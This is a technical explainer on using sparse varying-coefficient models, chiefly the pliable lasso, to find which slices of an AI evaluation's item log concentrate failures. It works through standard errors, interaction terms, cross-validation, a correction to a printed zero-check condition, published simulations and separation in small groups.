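# Sparse varying-coefficient models for finding which evaluation slices drive a model's failure rate

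## Failure rates by slice and the regression tools used to explain them

A sparse varying-coefficient model is a regression in which the effect of one variable on an outcome may differ from group to group, and in which a penalty sets most of those differences to exactly zero. Statisticians introduced varying coefficients in the early 1990s and the penalty, the lasso, in 1996. Researchers have used them mostly on medical, economic and genetic data, but they are also useful in AI evaluation. An evaluator runs a system on many test prompts, grades the responses and reports one number, such as a 10% failure rate. That rate could come from a system that fails one time in ten on every kind of prompt, or from one that works for nearly everyone but breaks down for one kind of user making one kind of request. A sparse varying-coefficient model can search the graded responses for the places where failures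 concentrate. Such a search often finds apparent concentrations even when there are none, so the main question is whether to believe its result.

Many evaluators already break the overall failure rate down by task domain, product line or user segment. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, call this practice disaggregated evaluation, following a 2021 paper by Barocas and colleagues. Each part of the breakdown is a slice, a subset of the graded responses that share a stated property. A slice's gap is the failure rate inside it minus the failure rate outside it, in percentage points.

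### The item log

The data are a log with one row per item. An item is one graded unit, usually one response to one prompt, with an outcome of 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Each row also contains features of the item, such as the prompt's type, its length, and the user group it came from. The last column, which is easy to leave out, identifies the item's cluster. A cluster is a set of items whose outcomes are correlated, such as several responses to the same prompt.

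| Item | Prompt (cluster) | User group | Prompt type | Length in words | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P001 | 3 | 7 | 42 | 1 |
| 2 | P001 | 3 | 7 | 42 | 1 |
| 3 | P001 | 3 | 7 | 42 | 0 |
| 6 | P002 | 1 | 2 | 118 | 0 |

Without the cluster column, an evaluator cannot tell whether a system is erratic on every prompt or reliably fails a few. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, describes language models that averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about formal fallacies. On the table task, the models were more consistent across attempts at the same question, and more of the variation was between questions.

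Suppose an evaluation collects five responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 5,000 items, and 10% of them are failures. Each prompt belongs to one of 8 user groups and one of 12 prompt types, which makes 96 cells of about 10 prompts, or 52 items, each. One cell, user group 3 with prompt type 7, has a true failure rate of 30%. The other 95 must fail about 9.8% of the time for the overall rate to be 10%, so the bad cell has a gap of about 20 points.

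### How a table of slices runs out of data

The obvious first step is to compute the failure rate in every cell and look for high ones. How far such a rate strays by luck depends on its standard error, the typical distance between an observed rate and the true one. If $n$ items fail independently with probability $p$, each outcome has variance $p(1-p)$, their average has variance $p(1-p)/n$, and the standard error is the square root of that:

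$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a typical cell this is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / 52} \approx 0.042$, or 4.2 percentage points. The same formula gives the values for the other levels of the table, including a further split by five languages at the bottom.

| Level | Slices | Items per slice | Standard error at a 10% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole evaluation | 1 | 5,000 | 0.4 points |
| User group | 8 | 625 | 1.2 points |
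| Prompt type | 12 | 417 | 1.5 points |
| Group × type | 96 | 52 | 4.2 points |
| Group × type × language | 480 | 10 | 9.3 points |

The coarse slices have small standard errors but dilute the fault. User group 3 as a whole would fail about 11.5% of the time and prompt type 7 about 12.3%, both less than two standard errors above the rest. In its own cell, the fault stands out by nearly five standard errors. A milder fault would not stand out even there, because a cell with a true failure rate of 15% is little more than one standard error above the average. With 96 cells, the highest observed rate will probably be well above 10% even if all the cells have the same true rate.

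The 4.2 points also understate the uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that the formula requires independent draws, and several answers to one question are not independent. Five responses to one prompt tend to fail together, so they provide less information than responses to five separate prompts, and the variance grows by a factor called the design effect.

The usual error bars, which add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, are also unreliable for small slices. When a slice contains no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, as if the rate were known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with known true rates and found that nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time at 100 items. They recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval,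 an older formula for proportions. For a cell with 5 failures in 52 items, the Wilson interval runs from about 4% to 21%, which is too wide to show whether the cell's failure rate is low or fairly high.

Real slices vary more in size than these. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical evaluation set that also has 5,000 records. It contains 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and 6 Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age band and ethnicity, 8 have fewer than ten records and nearly half have fewer than 25. Evaluators tend to drop such groups or merge them into a category like "other", which hides any harm specific to them. The evalstats package, introduced in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), reports no statistics for fewer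 than 15 items. Under that rule, most of the 480 cells in the last row of the table would be blank.

### Logistic regression and interactions

A regression gets around part of the shortage by letting cells share information. If prompt type 7 is hard for everybody, all 417 of its items can help to show it. For outcomes that are 0 or 1 the standard tool is logistic regression, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, also take as their starting point for graded items. Write $y_i$ for the outcome of item $i$ and $p_i$ for its probability of failure. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the item has prompt type $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $z_{ik}$ be 1 if it comes from user group $k$ and 0 otherwise. The model is

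$$\eta_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{12}\beta_j x_{ij} + \sum_{k=1}^{8}\theta_{0k} z_{ik}$$

The left side is the log-odds of failure, which can take any value while the implied probability stays between 0 and 1. A failure rate of 10% corresponds to log-odds of −2.20. Adding 0.69 doubles the odds and raises the rate to about 18%. With one prompt type and one user group as the baseline, the model has 19 free parameters instead of 96.

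The saving comes from an assumption, namely that a prompt type shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every user group. The bad cell violates it. The textbook chapter *Interactions* defines an interaction as present when the effect of one predictor on the outcome varies with the value of another, and the usual way to allow for one is to add products of the two variables:

$$\eta_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j}\beta_j x_{ij} + \sum_{k}\theta_{0k} z_{ik} + \sum_{j}\sum_{k}\theta_{jk}\, x_{ij} z_{ik}$$

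The example needs only one product term. Going from 9.8% to 30% moves the log-odds from −2.22 to −0.85, so $\theta_{7,3}$ is about 1.37 and all the other $\theta_{jk}$ are zero. But an evaluator does not know this beforehand, and a model with every product term has as many free parameters as there are cells, so it reproduces the 96 observed rates exactly, including their random variation.

Whether an interaction exists depends on the scale. Suppose the baseline failure rate is 5%, and a prompt type and a user group each raise it to 10%. With no interaction on the log-odds scale, the combination fails 19% of the time, whereas adding the two increases to the baseline would give 15%. A cell in a table of percentages can therefore look unusually bad even when the two main effects fully account for its failure rate.

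### The lasso and its tuning parameter

If most of the $\theta_{jk}$ are zero, the fitting procedure should be able to leave them there. The lasso does this by charging for the absolute size of the coefficients. Tibshirani and Friedman (2018), in *A Pliable Lasso*, state it for numerical outcomes, where it minimises squared error plus the penalty. For logistic regression the first term becomes the negative log-likelihood, a measure of how badly the predicted probabilities fit the outcomes, and the lasso minimises

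$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i\eta_i - \log\big(1+e^{\eta_i}\big)\Big] + \lambda\Big(\sum_j|\beta_j| + \sum_k|\theta_{0k}| + \sum_{j,k}|\theta_{jk}|\Big)$$

with $N = 5{,}000$ here. The tuning parameter $\lambda$ sets the price. Each unit of a coefficient costs $\lambda$ however small the coefficient is, so a term that improves the fit by less than that stays at exactly zero. In the simplest setting, squared error with uncorrelated and equally scaled predictors, the result has a closed form. If $b$ is the unpenalised estimate, the lasso estimate is

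$$\text{sign}(b)\,\max(|b|-\lambda,\,0)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, an estimate of 0.3 becomes 0 and an estimate of 1.37 becomes 0.87. If the bad cell's coefficient shrank by the same 0.5, its estimated failure rate would drop from 30% to about 21%. This shrinkage adds some bias towards zero but reduces the estimate's variance.

Herlihy and colleagues apply the same penalty directly to the table of slice rates. They use one indicator for each attribute value and one for each slice, and give noisier slices less weight in the fit. At $\lambda = 0$ their method returns the original table. As $\lambda$ grows, every slice's estimated rate moves towards the same weighted average, and the error is usually smallest at a value of $\lambda$ between these extremes.

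To find that middle value, analysts use cross-validation. They divide the items into, say, ten parts or folds, fit the model on nine, predict the failures in the tenth, and repeat until every fold has had its turn. Writing $\hat p_i^{(-f)}(\lambda)$ for the predicted failure probability of item $i$ from the fit that left out its fold $f$, they compute

$$\text{CV}(\lambda) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{f=1}^{10}\sum_{i\in f}\Big[y_i\log\hat p_i^{(-f)}(\lambda) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\hat p_i^{(-f)}(\lambda)\big)\Big]$$

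for a range of values and take the $\lambda$ with the lowest score. The five responses to one prompt should go into the same fold, since otherwise the model gets tested on prompts it has already seen. Fan and Zhang (2008), in *Statistical methods with varying coefficient models*, give the equivalent advice for repeated measurements on people, which is to leave out the whole person at once.

Cross-validation selects for prediction accuracy, which is not quite the same goal as finding bad slices. Huang, Breheny and Ma (2012), in *A Selective Review of Group Selection in High-Dimensional Models*, explain that the lasso shrinks large coefficients too much and tends to include unimportant variables to compensate. They also cite a 2006 result that the lasso does not reliably select the right variables when the analyst chooses $\lambda$ by prediction error.

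### Varying-coefficient models

Fan and Zhang report that Cleveland, Grosse and Shyu introduced varying-coefficient models in 1991 and that Hastie and Tibshirani extended them in 1993. These models keep a familiar regression but let its coefficients vary as functions of other variables, called modifiers. One of Fan and Zhang's examples is infant mortality in China. The usual logistic regression assumes that the impact of each risk factor is constant over time, which is implausible for a country that had changed so much since 1949. A 2007 analysis with time-varying coefficients found that the impacts did change over time.

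In the notation of the example, with $z_i$ for the user group of item $i$, the model is

$$\eta_i = \beta_0(z_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{12}\beta_j(z_i)\,x_{ij}$$

Berger, Tutz and Schmid (2017), in *Tree-Structured Modelling of Varying Coefficients*, give Hastie and Tibshirani's general form, in which each feature can have a modifier of its own. The version here has one shared set of modifiers for every coefficient, as in *VCBART* (2020), a Bayesian variant. If the modifier is continuous, such as the date or the length of the conversation, $\beta_j(\cdot)$ is typically a smooth curve. If it is a category, Berger and colleagues note, the function is just a list with one value per category. Each such value splits into a common part and a deviation:

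$$\beta_j(z_i) = \beta_j + \sum_{k=1}^{8}\theta_{jk} z_{ik}$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the main effect of prompt type $j$, and $\theta_{jk}$ is the modifying effect, the amount by which user group $k$ changes that effect. Substituting this expression into the model gives back the logistic regression with all its product terms. The varying-coefficient model is therefore the same as the interaction model when the variables are categorical, and it has the same 96-cell problem.

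The different name does reflect a different division of the variables, into features that affect failure and modifiers that change those effects. Traditional methods, as Berger and colleagues observe, take the modifiers as given and estimate how a coefficient varies with them, although in practice the analyst seldom knows which variables modify which effects. Sparse versions, such as the pliable lasso of Tibshirani and Friedman, put a lasso-type penalty on the $\theta_{jk}$, and the terms that remain nonzero are taken as the selected slices.

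### Three uses of the word "hierarchical"

Papers on these models use "hierarchical" for three unrelated things, and a method may have any one of them without the others.

A **hierarchy constraint** allows a modifying effect in a regression to be nonzero only if the corresponding main effect is also nonzero. Tibshirani and Friedman distinguish strong hierarchy, which requires both main effects of an interaction, from weak hierarchy, which requires at least one. Under strong hierarchy, $\theta_{7,3}$ could be nonzero only if the main effects for prompt type 7 and user group 3 were both nonzero.

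**Nested slices.** The categories of nested slices form a hierarchy. Kawano and colleagues show a taxonomy from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public benchmark collection, that groups 34 task types into five benchmarks. In the running example, the bad cell is part of both user group 3 and prompt type 7, so excess failures in the cell raise the failure rate of both larger slices.

**Multilevel priors.** A Bayesian multilevel, or hierarchical, model treats the coefficients as draws from a shared distribution, for instance $\theta_{jk} \sim \text{Normal}(0, \tau^2)$, and estimates its spread $\tau$ from the data. Luettgau and colleagues do this with a model's average scores in different domains. The resulting estimates are partially pooled, meaning that slices with few items move towards the common mean while slices with many items stay near their own rate. A normal prior shrinks coefficients without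 setting any to exactly zero, so it does not by itself produce a list of selected slices. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for closely related mixed models in the NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* describes hierarchical regressions as still largely absent from practice.

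### Estimating, selecting and explaining

An evaluator might use an item log for any of three purposes, and a method that suits one may work poorly for another.

Estimation gives a failure rate for every slice, so the natural measure of success is the average error over all 96 cells. Shrinkage usually reduces this average because it improves the estimates for the many ordinary cells by more, in total, than it worsens those for the few exceptional ones. It may still estimate the failure rate of the 30% cell at 21%.

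Selection means naming the few slices that differ from the rest. It is judged by how many of the named slices are false alarms and how many real ones are missing. Accurate estimates do not guarantee good selection, as the 2006 result on choosing $\lambda$ by prediction error shows. *Interactions* separates interactions that the investigators specified in advance, for example in a trial protocol, from those that emerge during the analysis, and recommends confirming critical ones in independent samples. Nearly everything a sparse model selects from a long list of cells emerges during the analysis.

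Explaining a slice's failure rate means saying why it differs from the others. Perhaps user group 3 writes much longer prompts of type 7, and the system fails on long prompts whoever sends them. Adding prompt length to the regression would then shrink $\theta_{7,3}$ towards zero. Users in that cell would still see failures 30% of the time, but the engineers would know to work on long prompts. Herlihy and colleagues separate explanation from estimation. They estimate the rates with the lasso, and they look for explanations by testing whether adding a set of variables to an ordinary regression significantly improves its fit.

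Herlihy and colleagues found that, in their medical data, accuracy still differed between demographic groups after they accounted for clinical history and readmission rates. The same tests detected no variation between groups in false negatives, meaning patients whom the system should have referred for extra care but did not. The intervals for false negatives were so wide that they attributed this result to small samples and did not treat it as evidence of equal performance.

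## The pliable lasso and how it lets an effect vary between slices

The pliable lasso of Tibshirani and Friedman ties each prompt type's main effect to its eight modifying effects, so a prompt type can stay out of the model, enter with one effect for all user groups, or enter with an effect that differs for some of them. An ordinary lasso would treat each of the 96 combinations of prompt type and user group as a separate, unrelated coefficient.

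### The objective, term by term

For a numerical outcome, the prediction for item $i$ is

$$\hat y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_k \theta_{0k} z_{ik} + \sum_j x_{ij}\Big(\beta_j + \sum_k \theta_{jk} z_{ik}\Big)$$

This is the varying-coefficient model from before, without the log-odds. Only the penalty is new. Write $\theta_j$ for the list of modifying effects of predictor $j$, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ for the length of a list of numbers, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. The pliable lasso minimises

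$$J = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2 + (1-\alpha)\lambda\sum_j\Big(\|(\beta_j,\theta_j)\|_2 + \|\theta_j\|_2\Big) + \alpha\lambda\sum_{j,k}|\theta_{jk}|$$

The first term measures misfit. The norm $\|(\beta_j,\theta_j)\|_2$ penalizes predictor $j$'s main effect and modifying effects together, so it can set them all to zero. The norm $\|\theta_j\|_2$ penalizes the modifying effects again, so it can set all of them to zero while the main effect remains. The absolute values at the end are a lasso on the individual modifying effects, so an effect can differ in one user group and stay the same in the other seven. The penalties don't include the intercepts $\beta_0$ and $\theta_{0k}$.

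As before, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, divides it between the norms and the absolute values. CVXR's *Prototyping the pliable lasso*, a worked example for a general-purpose optimiser, gives $\alpha$ a default of 0.5. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the fit approaches that of the ordinary lasso, with no modifying effects. This happens because $\alpha$ multiplies the term that selects individual modifying effects, while the penalty on a main effect is weighted by only $(1-\alpha)\lambda$. At $\alpha = 0.99$, $\lambda$ has to be 100 times as large as at $\alpha = 0$ to penalise main effects equally, and each modifying effect is then penalised about 100 times as heavily as a main effect.

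### Why a modifying effect brings its main effect with it

Suppose first that $\theta_j$ is zero. The joint norm is then $|\beta_j|$, which has a corner at zero. Moving $\beta_j$ from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.1 to the norm, so a weak main effect stays at exactly zero, as in the ordinary lasso.

Now suppose that $\theta_j$ has length 1. Moving $\beta_j$ from 0 to 0.1 changes the norm from 1 to $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005. That is one twentieth of the earlier cost, and for smaller moves the ratio is smaller still, because the slope of the norm in the direction of $\beta_j$ is

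$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\beta_j}\|(\beta_j,\theta_j)\|_2 = \frac{\beta_j}{\|(\beta_j,\theta_j)\|_2}$$

which is zero at $\beta_j = 0$. The corner has gone. The main effect now stays at zero only if the data pull it in neither direction, and in real data there is nearly always some pull. The reverse does not hold, since $\|\theta_j\|_2$ has its own corner at $\theta_j = 0$ whatever the main effect is.

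The resulting hierarchy constraint is asymmetric, because a modifying effect needs a nonzero main effect for its prompt type but not for its user group. Tibshirani (2019) calls this "a key assumption" in the conference slides *Statistical Learning and Sparsity with applications to biomedicine*. The constraint is weaker than it may sound, since any nonzero main effect satisfies it, even one of 0.001. Davoudabadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extend the method to grouped predictors in *A Sparse-Group Pliable Lasso*, and they describe their own hierarchy as encouraged but not strictly enforced. Their penalty includes $|\beta_j|$ as a separate term, which restores the corner at $\beta_j = 0$.

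### The algorithm

The objective is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Tibshirani and Friedman start from a large $\lambda$ and work downwards, using each solution as the starting point for the next. At each $\lambda$ they cycle through the predictors until the coefficients stop changing. Let $r_{(-j)}$ be the residual when the model leaves out predictor $j$, let $X_j$ be that predictor's column of data, and let $W_j$ hold its products with the modifiers. $S(\cdot,t)$ applies soft-thresholding, the lasso's closed-form rule from earlier, to each entry of a list, with $t$ in place of $\lambda$.

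1. **Intercepts.** Regress the current residual on the modifiers by least squares to update $\beta_0$ and $\theta_0$.
2. **Zero check.** Test whether the whole block $(\beta_j,\theta_j)$ should be zero. If so, go on to the next predictor.
3. **Soft-thresholding.** Otherwise compute the main effect as if there were no modifying effects, $\hat\beta_j = (N/\|X_j\|_2^2)\,S(X_j^Tr_{(-j)}/N,\ (1-\alpha)\lambda)$. To see whether $\theta_j$ can stay at zero, subtract $X_j\hat\beta_j$ from the residual, multiply what remains by $W_j^T/N$, and soft-threshold the result at $\alpha\lambda$. If its length is at most $(1-\alpha)\lambda$, all the modifying effects of this predictor stay at zero.
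4. **Joint update.** Otherwise estimate $\beta_j$ and $\theta_j$ together by repeated gradient steps, shrinking the block after each step.

Visiting a predictor takes on the order of $N \cdot K$ operations for $K$ modifiers, compared with $N$ for the ordinary lasso. The checks limit the slow fourth step to the few predictors that need it.

All of this assumes squared-error loss. For failures coded 0 or 1, Tibshirani and Friedman only sketch the extension, which repeatedly replaces the log-likelihood with a weighted squared-error approximation around the current estimates. In *A pliable lasso for the Cox model*, Du and Tibshirani (2018) carried this out for the standard regression model of survival times and also used a version for binary outcomes.

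### An error in the printed zero check

The 2018 preprint gives the wrong condition for step 2. Let $c = (1-\alpha)\lambda$, let $a = |X_j^Tr_{(-j)}/N|$ be the size of the main-effect gradient, and let $s = \|S(W_j^Tr_{(-j)}/N,\ \alpha\lambda)\|_2$ be the length of the modifier gradient after soft-thresholding. The preprint sets the block to zero if $a \le c$ and $s \le 2c$.

At a minimum, the pull of the data has to balance the slope of the penalty. A penalty with a corner at zero has a whole range of slopes there, called subgradients, and zero is the solution if some slope in the range restores the balance:

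$$\frac{X_j^Tr_{(-j)}}{N} = c\,u, \qquad \frac{W_j^Tr_{(-j)}}{N} = c\,(u_2+u_3) + \alpha\lambda\, v$$

Here $u$ and $u_2$ come from the joint norm, $u_3$ from $\|\theta_j\|_2$, and $v$ from the absolute values. Each entry of $v$ lies between −1 and 1, and $u_3$ has length at most 1. Because $u$ and $u_2$ are two parts of the slope of the same norm, they jointly satisfy $u^2 + \|u_2\|_2^2 \le 1$. The preprint instead limits each to 1 separately, which leads to its two bounds.

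With the shared limit, the condition comes out in three steps. The term in $v$ can cancel up to $\alpha\lambda$ of each entry of the modifier gradient, which leaves a list of length $s$. The term in $u_3$ can cancel a further length of $c$, which leaves $\max(0, s-c)$. The joint norm has to cover this remainder and the main-effect gradient $a$ at the same time, so the block is zero exactly when

$$a^2 + \max(0,\ s-c)^2 \le c^2$$

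Take $a = 0.018$, $s = 0.038$ and $c = 0.02$. Both printed bounds hold, since 0.018 is below 0.02 and 0.038 is below 0.04. But the left side of the joint condition, $0.018^2 + 0.018^2 = 0.000648$, exceeds the right side, 0.0004, so the printed check excludes a predictor that belongs in the model.

The two rules disagree only when $a$ is just below $c$ and $s$ is just below $2c$, a region that makes up about 11% of the area the printed bounds allow. If $\alpha$ is 0, so that $s$ does not depend on $\lambda$, the predictor in the example should enter when $c$ falls to about 0.023, but under the printed rule it enters at 0.019. The error therefore delays a predictor's entry but does not exclude it permanently. When the modifiers are 0/1 indicators for separate user groups, the main-effect gradient is the sum of the groups' gradients, and $s$ can exceed $a$ only if some of these are positive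 and others negative. The prompt types at risk are therefore those that raise failures in some groups and lower them in others.

Du and Tibshirani state the shared limit correctly in their appendix and then print the same two separate bounds. The abstract of Tibshirani and Friedman's journal version, published in September 2019, still describes the screening rules as exact. RDocumentation's *The Pliable Lasso* (2020) lists an R package that Tibshirani maintains, last updated in February 2020. Whatever the software, an evaluator can check its solution by computing $a$ and $s$ for every excluded predictor at that solution and applying the joint condition, or by minimising $J$ with a general convex solver, as the CVXR example does, and comparing the results.

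### Simulations

Tibshirani and Friedman's first example has 100 observations, 20 normally distributed predictors and one binary modifier. Three predictors matter. The first always has an effect of 3. Depending on the modifier, the second has an effect of 5 or 2 and the third an effect of 1 or 4. At the $\lambda$ chosen by cross-validation, the pliable lasso found all three and let the effects of the correct two vary with the modifier. It also gave small coefficients to some predictors that had no effect. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.3, so the signal's variance is more than 300 times the noise's, a higher ratio than in evaluation data.

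The main comparison uses 100 observations, 10 or 50 predictors and four real effects, two of which depend on a modifier. It tests the pliable lasso against the ordinary lasso, gradient boosting (a sum of many small decision trees) and glinternet, another interaction method. Tibshirani and Friedman ran 20 simulations and tried two variants meant to favour the other methods. One reduced the predictors to 0 or 1, which should help the trees, and the other gave the modifiers strong main effects, which should help glinternet. The pliable lasso did best every time. All the methods ran with default settings, and they note that gradient boosting and glinternet might do better with other settings.

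Du and Tibshirani counted the modifying effects that each method got right and wrong, which matters more for finding slices. They simulated 100 survival times with 10 predictors, 4 or 20 binary modifiers and four true modifying effects. The modifying effects belong to predictors with main effects in the hierarchical design and to predictors without main effects in the other design. The table converts their average error counts into the number of true effects found.

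| Design | Modifiers | Method | True modifying effects found, of 4 | False ones selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 4 | Pliable lasso | 1.60 | 8.75 |
| Hierarchical | 4 | Lasso with all products | 3.05 | 7.90 |
| Hierarchical | 20 | Pliable lasso | 0.65 | 13.75 |
| Hierarchical | 20 | Lasso with all products | 1.15 | 6.50 |
| Not hierarchical | 4 | Pliable lasso | 1.60 | 9.10 |
| Not hierarchical | 4 | Lasso with all products | 3.95 | 10.05 |
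| Not hierarchical | 20 | Pliable lasso | 0.35 | 20.75 |
| Not hierarchical | 20 | Lasso with all products | 1.55 | 8.35 |

The pliable lasso predicted new data better than the lasso with all products in three of these four settings. Yet at least 84% of the modifying effects it selected were false, and in every setting it found fewer of the true ones than the lasso did. A hundred partly censored survival times are much less data than 5,000 graded items, so the percentages will not carry over, but the gap between how well the method predicts and how well it selects probably will. Du and Tibshirani say that neither method selected interactions well, and suggest using a smaller model than the one cross-validation picks. *PliableBVS* (2026) instead proposes a Bayesian version, and reports fewer false discoveries than the pliable lasso in all its simulations.

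### Degrees of freedom

The degrees of freedom of a fit measure how closely its predictions follow the particular data it came from:

$$\text{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \text{Cov}(y_i, \hat y_i)$$

with $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. In an ordinary regression this equals the number of coefficients. One might expect the lasso to use up more, since it also searches for the best predictors, but its shrinkage offsets the search. Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani, in *On the “degrees of freedom” of the lasso*, proved that the number of nonzero coefficients is an unbiased estimate.

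Tibshirani and Friedman had no such proof for the pliable lasso, so they simulated 100 observations with 5, 10, 20 or 50 predictors, once with real effects and once with none, and estimated the covariances by resampling. The number of nonzero main effects roughly matched the degrees of freedom, a pattern they call a rough conjecture. Counting the modifying effects as well gave far too high a number. They attribute the overcount to the hierarchy constraint, which limits how many modifying effects can enter, and to the shrinkage of those that do.

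A model with 4 main effects and 20 modifying effects may therefore overfit about as much as a regression with 4 coefficients. This helps prediction, but it is little evidence that the modifying effects of the 20 slices are real. They add so little overfitting partly because each one is small, and predictors with no effect also got small coefficients in the first simulation.

### The bad cell on the way into the model

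In the running example, the prompt types are the predictors and the user groups are the modifiers. To show the order in which terms enter the model, we use expected counts to remove random variation, leave the indicators as zeros and ones, and set $\alpha = 0.5$.

With only the intercepts in the model, the fitted failure rate for user group 3 is 11.5%, so the model predicts 6 failures among the 52 items in the bad cell. The cell has 15.6, an excess of 9.6. The other prompts of type 7 fail at the rates the model predicts, so the excess for prompt type 7 as a whole is also 9.6. As $\lambda$ falls, the main effect $\beta_7$ enters first, when $cN$ drops below 9.6. The model then predicts extra failures on type 7 for every user group, which is wrong for seven of the eight. The modifying effect $\theta_{7,3}$ is subject to two further penalties, so it enters only when $\lambda$ has fallen to a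 little under half the value at which $\beta_7$ entered.

If items were independent, chance would typically move the failure count in an ordinary cell about 2 away from its expected value, and the counts in the most extreme of the 96 cells five or six away. When $\theta_{7,3}$ enters, a cell needs an excess of nearly 9 to get its own modifying effect, so for a while the only modifying effect in the model is likely to be the right one. False main effects can already enter at that point, because the count for a whole prompt type varies by about 6 and a main effect needs an excess of only about 4.4. If $\lambda$ falls by roughly another 40%, chance excesses in single cells start to enter too. Cross-validation won't necessarily choose a $\lambda$ above that level.

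Swapping the predictors and modifiers gives a different model. With user groups as predictors and prompt types as modifiers, the penalties would apply to 8 blocks instead of 12, and the 12 prompt types would have the unpenalized intercepts. The choice determines which failure rates the pliable lasso shrinks, though it would make no difference in an ordinary regression that includes every product of a predictor and a modifier.

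### Small groups and free intercepts

The pliable lasso does not penalise $\theta_0$, so it does not shrink a user group's base rate towards those of the other groups. This hardly matters in the running example, where each group has 625 items. But if a ninth group had 12 items and 4 of them failed, the model would fit the 33% failure rate without shrinking it, apart from what the prompt types explain. The unpenalised terms can also dominate the result, as in Tibshirani and Friedman's model of crime rates in American states, where the intercepts were the largest of the group-specific terms.

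In a logistic fit, a group without failures causes a worse problem, called separation. If a group has its own intercept and none of its $n$ items fail, its part of the log-likelihood is $-n\log(1+e^{\eta})$, where $\eta$ is the log-odds of failure. For 12 items this is −0.58 at log-odds of −3, −0.03 at −6 and −0.001 at −9. It keeps rising as the log-odds fall, so no finite value maximises it, and the estimate moves towards minus infinity until the software stops. A group with a true failure rate of 10% has a 28% chance of showing no failures in 12 independent items, and a higher chance if the items come from only two or three prompts.

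Separation can also let a few items determine which $\lambda$ cross-validation selects. Suppose all the failures in a small group come from one prompt. The five responses to that prompt belong in the same fold, for the reasons given earlier, so when that fold is the test set, the training data contain no failures from the group. The model then predicts a failure probability near zero for items that did fail. At a predicted probability of one in a million, a single failure adds 13.8 to the cross-validation score before averaging, compared with about 0.3 for a typical item.

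Penalising the squares of the intercepts $\theta_{0k}$ as well fixes this. Even a small penalty makes every estimate finite, and a stronger one pulls the base rates of small groups towards the common rate.

### Effects that reverse between groups

If a prompt type raises the log-odds of failure by 0.7 in four user groups and lowers them by 0.7 in the other four, its average effect is zero. The pliable lasso allows modifying effects only alongside a main effect, which might suggest that it would miss this pattern. Opposing modifying effects do arise in practice. In Tibshirani's slides, for example, a model of air pollution in Chinese cities has modifying effects of northwest wind that point in opposite directions in different cities.

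Whether a main effect is zero depends on how the analyst codes the modifiers. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani (2026), in *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling*, repeat an old argument of McCullagh and Nelder. If an effect is $\beta_1 + \gamma z$ with $\beta_1 = 0$, adding a constant to $z$ makes the main effect nonzero without changing the predictions. With indicators that leave out a baseline group, $\beta_j$ is the effect of the prompt type in that group, here 0.7 or −0.7. With modifiers centred on their means, $\beta_j$ is the average effect, which is zero. Tibshirani and Friedman standardise both sets of variables by default, so their $\beta_j$ is the average effect.

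They tested such a case. In their scenario B, 100 observations with 50 predictors come from a simulated trial with a random treatment $w$ of 0 or 1, and the outcome is

$$y = x_1(w-0.5) + x_2 + 2x_3 + 2\epsilon$$

The effect of $x_1$ is 0.5 in treated patients and −0.5 in untreated ones. The pliable lasso estimated the treatment effects better than causal forests, a leading method for this task that averages many decision trees. This surprised Tibshirani and Friedman, who suggested that a chance imbalance between the treatment arms had given $x_1$ a small main effect.

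The joint zero condition offers a simpler explanation. With $a = 0$ it reduces to $s \le 2c$, so a predictor with no main-effect gradient still enters once its modifier gradient is large enough, and its main effect then becomes nonzero with almost no added penalty. The constraint therefore allows reversing effects but requires a larger gradient for them. With one modifier and $\alpha = 0.5$, the modifier gradient has to exceed $3c$, while the gradient for a plain main effect only has to exceed $c$. The model will therefore miss a weak reversal where it would detect an equally weak uniform effect.

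Scenario B is weak evidence because it involves one modifier and one rival at default settings, and its result concerns the accuracy of the estimates. Du and Tibshirani's non-hierarchical design also adds less than it appears to, because it becomes hierarchical after centring. Its modifiers are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so a predictor whose effect is 2 when the modifier is 1 and zero otherwise has an average effect of 1, which becomes its main effect once the modifier is centred. Their results support this, since their lasso without interactions selected an average of 4.35 main effects counted as false in this design and 1.55 in the other. An evaluator who suspects reversals should look at the 96 raw cell rates for prompt types with clear excesses in some groups and clear deficits in others.

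A fault in a single cell is easier to detect. It always adds to the average effect of its prompt type, though only by a fraction of its size, so the hierarchy constraint helps the pliable lasso find it.

### The same odds ratio, different percentage points

In a logistic model, an effect varies between groups if it differs in log-odds. Suppose a prompt type raises the failure rate from 5% to 10% in one user group. The odds rise from 0.053 to 0.111, a ratio of 2.11. In another group, where 40% of responses already fail, the same ratio raises the odds from 0.67 to 1.41 and the failure rate to about 58%. The prompt type raises the failure rate by 5 percentage points in the first group and 18 in the second, but every modifying effect in the model is zero because the odds ratio is the same in both groups.

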